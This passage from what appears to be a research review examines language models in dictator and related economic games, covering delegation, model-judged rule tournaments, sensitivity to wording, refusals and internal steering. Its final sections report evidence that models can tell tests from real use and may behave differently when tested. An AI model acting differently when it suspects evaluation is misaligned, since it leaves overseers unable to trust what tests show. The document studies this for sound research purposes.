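
Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis have found the opposite in the dictator game. Their first results, reported in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), show that people chose more generously when they delegated to AI than when they decided for themselves. In three other games, delegation made people less cooperative. These participants controlled the AI by setting its rules or goals, choosing its training data or writing its prompt. The dictator game results may differ because writing instructions in advance leads people to consider what they would approve of, whereas ChatGPT in the other experiment only carried out a payment. Neither study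 tests this explanation.

When a model gives away half the money of a user who wants to keep it, the model may have guessed the user's wishes wrongly, or it may have known them and been disloyal. Hua and Innes (2025) registered a trial, *AI as an Agent*, that could separate these explanations. They plan to tell ChatGPT 5 whose interests to favour, and sometimes whether the dictator prefers a fair or a selfish division. The trial is due to run until February 2027.

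### Rules that others can read

A user could also leave the agent less to guess by writing down a rule for it to apply. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studied what happens when everyone does this and can read everyone else's rule. The game works as follows:

1. Each player writes a rule in plain language for what to do as dictator. The rule can depend on the recipient's rule.
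2. A language model reads both rules and applies the dictator's. The dictator either shares the endowment equally or takes all of it.
3. Every rule plays both roles against every rule in the tournament, including itself.

The idea comes from earlier work on computer programs that read each other's code before playing. Some of those programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a harmless rewrite could stop them from cooperating. A language model can recognise two differently worded rules as equivalent, though it may misread one.

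The rule called Mirror shares only with recipients who would share with it. Against Selfish, which always takes, applying it is easy: Selfish wouldn't share, so Mirror takes too. Against Universalizability, it requires more steps. That rule shares if a population made up of copies of the recipient's rule would share with one another. To decide whether to share, the language model has to work out the following:

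- Mirror shares if Universalizability would share with Mirror.
- Universalizability would share with Mirror if copies of Mirror would share with each other.
- Each copy of Mirror shares if the other copy would share with it.

The last step is circular, because the rule is consistent with both copies sharing and with both copies taking. Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the rules, decided that they would share because a rule of this kind is cooperative in spirit. Mirror therefore shared with Universalizability, which also shared when the roles were reversed. Their cooperation thus depended partly on how the model interpreted the rule's wording.

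The table shows the final scores for the nine rules in the tournament.

| Rule | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative rules that don't share with selfish ones | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Other rules that reward cooperation | 56.30 |
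| Anti-exploiter | Rules that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Rules whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Rules that respond to the recipient's rule in a complex way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | 40.43 |

The rules that ignored the recipient came last. Mirror's lead over Cooperation coalition is tiny and could easily disappear against a different set of opponents. The language model mattered little. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78.

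Well-meaning rules didn't always cooperate with each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other.

### Why does sharing pay?

In an ordinary dictator game, a selfish player gains nothing by sharing because nobody responds to the choice. Here, the other players' rules respond to the text of a player's rule. A player can't publish a generous rule and then take the money, because the language model decides from the published text.

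Glass assumes that each extra unit of money matters less than the last, and values an amount v at ln(1 + v). With an endowment of 60, keeping everything is worth ln 61 = 4.11 to the dictator, and keeping half is worth ln 31 = 3.43. An equal split therefore leaves the dictator 0.68 worse off and the recipient, who would otherwise get nothing, 3.43 better off.

Selfish saved 0.68 each time it took instead of sharing, but only Generous shared with it. Mirror gave up a total of 5.4 by sharing in eight games, and eight dictators shared with it. It received seven more shares than Selfish, and these were worth 24.0.

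This result depends on diminishing returns. If every unit were worth the same, two players would each total 60 across both roles whether they shared (30 as dictator and 30 as recipient) or took everything (60 as dictator and nothing as recipient), so sharing would bring no overall gain. The players must also have some chance of being the recipient, because someone who is certain to be the dictator every time doesn't need others to share. Finally, enough of the other players must reward sharing, because a player who switches to a sharing rule gains nothing in a group where everyone else always takes.

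In Liu's negotiations, by contrast, revealing information hurt the user. If the other side knows a user's limit, it can work out how little it can get away with offering, whereas it can use a rule like Mirror's to see how to behave if it wants a share. A published rule is useful only if others can trust the agent to follow it. The tournament guarantees that the agent will. Outside the tournament, as Glass notes, people would have to investigate how an AI system really behaves, and the system might behave differently when tested.

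## What does a model's choice in these games measure?

An AI system that shares in an experiment may not share anywhere else. When a model gives away half of $10, it may have a stable disposition to share. But it may also be repeating what it has read about dictator games, responding to some detail of the instructions, or behaving well because it has noticed the test. These explanations make different predictions:

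| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A stable disposition | Similar choices under any neutral wording, sensible changes when the price of giving changes, and similar conduct outside the game |
| A recalled textbook answer | The choice appears in the famous version and weakens when researchers disguise the game or change its content |
| Obedience to wording | The choice changes with words that leave the payoffs alone |
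| A display for the tester | The choice changes when the model has reason to believe that nobody is testing it |

The explanations can overlap, since a model may have learned a lasting habit of splitting evenly from the same textbooks it would be recalling. If it splits evenly in every setting, the origin of the habit hardly matters to the people whose money it divides.

### How much depends on the wording?

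In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's usual behaviour from the effects of any one prompt. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game by hand and ran each one ten times on eight models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time. Four of the system prompts were empty or very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other four were long prompts from the companies behind DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

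Most of the models typically chose an even split, whatever the prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't, they usually gave more than half, although Qwen 2.5 was more inclined to keep the money. The short system prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. The long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made several models much more generous, while Claude's had little effect. The paper lists Llama and DeepSeek both among the models that changed and among those that hardly did, so their results are unclear. Chat products normally run with long system prompts, so results from a test that uses only "You are a helpful assistant" may not apply to the product people use.

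Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, so it's hard to think of a preference that would explain the difference.

Repeating a single prompt can't reveal this kind of variation. If a model's average gift has a standard deviation of B between wordings, and its answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of W, the standard error of the overall average is

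√(B² ÷ number of wordings + W² ÷ total number of answers)

Suppose B is 15 percentage points and W is 10. A hundred answers to one wording give a standard error of about 15 points, while ten answers to each of ten wordings give about 5.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, with the same payoffs but different stories. For each model, they used some of the versions to fit a formula that predicts the model's choices from the payoffs, then applied the formula to a version they had left out. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to the left-out version itself. If a model responds only to payoffs, the two formulas should agree.

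The measure of disagreement runs from 0 to 1. Across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models, it averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries and 0.53 for the dictator game, which tied with the trust game for the highest average. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced disagreement by about 80% in games with an explicit payoff table, but slightly increased it in the dictator game.

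A score of 0.53 doesn't mean that giving changed by 53 percentage points. If one formula always predicted a gift of 40% and the other always predicted 50%, the score could be 1, the worst possible, even though the predictions differ by only 10 points. Averaged over the games, knowing which version a model had read explained only another 3 to 8% of the variation in its choices. This figure may well be higher for the dictator game alone.

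Dong and colleagues argue that a model aligned with its user's interests should ignore details that don't affect the payoffs. That is reasonable to ask of a model that handles someone's money, but people also react to words such as "steal" even when the payoffs are the same. A model that reacts to such words could still have a disposition, but researchers would need to test many wordings to measure it.

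The answer format can also affect a model's choice. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small Llama and Qwen models in five roles from four games. Having the models pick from a list of 21 options, instead of choosing a number freely, significantly changed 11 of the 20 results.

Models can be very consistent, however, when the wording stays the same. Wang and colleagues also gave them 25 decisions like Andreoni and Miller's, with varying prices of giving, and scored how closely the choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models averaged 0.97 to 1.00, compared with 0.86 to 0.97 in similar experiments on people. Consistent choices don't reveal the motive behind them, in either models or people.

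Models also differ in how readily they follow instructions. The economist Alvin Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, quotes a study of moral dilemmas by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim. GPT-4 kept choosing the utilitarian option even when told to decide by moral duties, while o3-mini followed the instruction. Researchers therefore have to measure obedience in each model rather than assume it explains every model's choices.

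### Does the model recognise the experiment?

Models learn from text that describes famous experiments and their results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this matters by varying whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented equivalent. The first comparison shows whether an effect depends on naming the experiment. If an effect disappears with invented content, it probably comes from memory of the textbook version.

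One test used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same wrong answer about which lines are equally long, then answers. People go along with the group roughly a third of the time. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, the model conformed 39% of the time if the prompt named the experiment. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group.

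Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearer sign of recall. When the prompt named the experiment and described a warm, cooperative persona, the model conformed 46% of the time with lines and 4% with symbols.

People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. gpt-oss-120B reproduced this pattern only when Bose's prompt named the experiment. The effect was larger with invented scenarios than with the textbook one, so the model can't just have been repeating the textbook figures. Even when the prompt named the sunk-cost experiment, the model never showed the sunk-cost effect, which is people's tendency to continue a bad project because they have already paid for it.

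Bose's design can't distinguish a model that recognises an experiment from one that follows its name. Telling a model that it is in a "conformity experiment" comes close to telling it to conform. Bose suggests using the wrong name, for example calling the Asch task a study of something else. A model that follows the label should then show the effect that the wrong name suggests.

Bose didn't test the dictator game. The closest evidence comes from Cook and colleagues' currency-trading version, which disguised the game but also changed the recipient.

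### Why do refusals matter?

Bose also asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of minimal groups. The model often declined, and its refusal rate depended heavily on whether it had a persona.

| Version of the task | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Textbook groups, not named | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
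| Invented groups, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Invented groups, not named | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

Playing a character may make the task seem more like fiction, but Bose tried only these two personas. Giving the model a name and no personality would show whether any identity has the same effect.

Researchers usually drop refusals and collect more answers until they have enough. This is harmless only if the model would have chosen the same way, on average, in the trials it refused. Suppose a model would give everything to the insider in 50 of 100 trials and split evenly in the other 50. Its favouritism is 0.5 on a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means giving everything to the insider. If it refuses 24 of the trials in which it would have favoured the insider, the remaining answers give 26 ÷ 76 = 0.34. If it refuses 24 even splits instead, they give 50 ÷ 76 = 0.66. With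 only two refusals, the result would be between 0.49 and 0.51. Two conditions could therefore appear to differ by about 0.16 only because the model refused more often in one of them.

A researcher can at least calculate how wrong the result might be. If m is the average among the answers and r is the share of refusals, the average without refusals would lie between

(1 − r) × m − r and (1 − r) × m + r

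because each missing answer could be anything from −1 to 1. Favouritism in Bose's named textbook version was between about 0.22 and 0.25 without a persona and with the agreeable one. Taking m as 0.23, the possible range is about −0.06 to 0.41 without a persona, but only 0.20 to 0.25 with the agreeable one. The first range includes both no favouritism and the human figure of about 0.35 that Bose uses for comparison.

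A model's refusal may be its considered answer. If a person declined to divide money by group membership, the refusal would be evidence about favouritism, and it would be odd to exclude that person from the results.

These refusals are easy to miss. Bose's program at first recorded them as unreadable answers, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones. Of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how many invalid answers they received. Einwiller and colleagues filtered out refusals. They also had each model convert its own free-form answers into numbers, so a model that misunderstood the game could have misread its answer as well.

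### What happens inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. They used a $100 dictator game and proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote two prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave 49.1% under the first and 22.1% under the second, compared with 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.
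2. They recorded the model's internal activity under both prompts. A tool called a sparse autoencoder then broke this activity down into simpler patterns, called features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas.
3. They scored each feature by how closely it matched the difference between the two prompts.
4. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that used other sums or words. They kept the features that ranked highly and pointed the same way every time, and selected the top 2,048, about 0.02% of the total.
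5. They exchanged the values of these features between the two prompts while leaving the words alone.

The score in the third step is

(activity under "generous" − activity under "selfish") · direction of the feature

where each term is a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Swapping the values moved giving in the expected direction. Most of the effect came from 328 features that tended to be more active when the model worked on reasoning problems. Replacing their values under the "generous" prompt with those from the "selfish" prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. The same replacement lowered giving by 1.0 point for 327 features linked to quicker judgements, and by 0.6 points for a similar number of randomly chosen features.

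Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences in these features into a single adjustment, f, and applied it under the neutral prompt:

new activity = old activity + α × f

Positive values of α moved gifts towards half, and negative values moved them towards zero. Cook and colleagues' adjustments had similar effects in other models.

The adjustment also worked in other games. In a trust game, the model decides how much to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without the adjustment, 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in an ultimatum game also rose when α was 1 and fell when α was −1.

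This is good evidence that the model's choices in different games share an internal cause, so it probably hasn't just memorised a separate answer for each game. The cause itself is less clear. The features come from comparing two instructions, so they may be what the model uses to play a generous or selfish character, and its usual tendency to give about half could have a different cause.

Results from the ultimatum game also suggest that "altruism" is the wrong name. A positive adjustment raised the lowest offer the model would accept, whereas a more generous responder would presumably accept less. A preference for equal division would explain both the higher minimum and the larger gifts.

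The adjustment may partly work in an even simpler way, by pushing the model from one familiar number to another. In all these games, the model had to write one number, and the fairer or more generous answer was the larger one. Some of the features made it more likely to write "zero", and others "split" or "50". Zhang and colleagues found that the adjustment hardly changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which is evidence against a general push towards larger numbers. But those puzzles have correct answers, which are probably harder to shift than a free choice. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a better test, because the generous answer would then be the smaller number.

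### What does "keeping" money mean to a model?

A language model has no use for real money, so it may treat the $10 as a score to maximise, as the property of a character it is playing, or as the user's money. A model that keeps everything may simply have decided that the task was to get the highest score.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic money for correct answers in tasks such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. The promise had no detectable effect on accuracy. That could be because money means nothing to the models or because they already do their best without it, so the result is little evidence of how they would divide money between themselves and someone else.

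The closest human comparison is a dictator game with imaginary money. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) compared real and imaginary money in online games with people in the United Kingdom. With £1 to divide, people gave about 42% on average whether the money was real or not. With £5, they gave an average of 31.4% when the money was real and 41.1% when it was imaginary. About ten points of the gap between models and people could therefore come from comparing models playing with imaginary money to people playing with real money.

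Imaginary money also made people's choices more alike. In the £1 game, more people split the pound evenly and fewer gave it all away when the money was imaginary. *Imagine being a nice guy* similarly found that even small real payments made equal choices less common and both spiteful and generous ones more common. So when many models cluster at an even split, their choices partly match what people do when no real money is at stake.

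However, people don't always believe that the money is imaginary. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 other people how likely it was that someone would receive real money. Fewer than 30% of those whose instructions called the payments hypothetical were sure that nobody would, compared with about 70% of those whose instructions said that the money was unfortunately not real. A fair comparison with a model needs the second wording.

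### Can models tell a test from real use?

People seldom ask a chatbot to share $10 with an anonymous stranger, so a dictator game probably looks like a test to a model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and computer tasks. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies did better than its predecessors.

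Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, using questions selected to bring out that ability in each model. They did not measure whether models wonder about tests unprompted, or behave differently when they suspect one. But they cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests. The closest evidence from allocation experiments is that GPT-4o mini stopped treating human outsiders fairly when its profile or memory suggested that the outsiders were simulated. Bose's named prompts, which also reveal to a model that it is in an experiment, changed some behaviours greatly and others not at all.

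A model that recognizes the game as a test may be performing for the tester, but recognition alone doesn't show that it is. People in laboratory experiments also know they are being studied, and ordinary hints about what the researchers want are estimated to have a small effect on their behavior.

### Do choices in games predict anything else?

If a game measures a disposition, choices in it should predict what a model does in ordinary work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between open-weight models' behaviour in cooperation games and how well teams of them perform scientific tasks. This is encouraging, but good teamwork is quite different from fair division. The link may also arise because more capable models both understand the games better and do better science, so a convincing test has to compare models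 of similar ability.

Research on models' values gives less reason for confidence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes studies in which models' stated values differed from the values they acted on, and one in which whether a model's values looked coherent depended on how the researchers asked. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a model to choose between two options makes its answers very sensitive to framing, and cites an experiment in which models' priorities shifted when they had more options. Many of the games in this field, including most of Charness and Rabin's, offer only two options.

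A person's choice in a single game also predicts their everyday behaviour poorly, but averaging over many choices improves the prediction. Averaging should help with models too if their answers vary around a stable tendency. It won't help if all the games share a feature that real tasks lack, such as being an obvious experiment.

### What should a sound study check?

Roth points out that experiments on the psychology of AI need not resemble those on people. A model starts each run with no memory of the earlier ones, so researchers can run checks that no human participant could go through. The evidence above suggests these:

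- Write at least ten neutral wordings before seeing any answers, and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between wordings as well as between answers.
- Run the game with its name, without it, with a wrong name and in an unfamiliar setting.
- Change the price of giving, and in half of the prompts ask how much the model keeps instead of how much it gives.
- Let the model answer freely unless the question requires a list of options. Leave out personas unless they are the subject of the study, as Wang and colleagues advise, because a persona can change both the choice and the chance of a refusal.
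- Report refusals and unreadable answers separately for every condition, with the range of results they allow.
- Publish the exact model version, the date and the full system prompt.
- Give people the same prompt, with a clear statement that the money isn't real.
- Test that the model understands the payoffs, but in separate runs. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions, and these make a game easier to compare with human experiments, but they also make it look more like a test.
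- Define a large family of games in advance and draw the test games from it at random. Manning and Horton show that this lets researchers compare how well two models predict people's choices across the whole family, including games that nobody has played.
- Include a realistic job in which dividing something is only one step, such as assigning shifts or sharing out a budget, and record a prediction from the games before looking at what the model does there.
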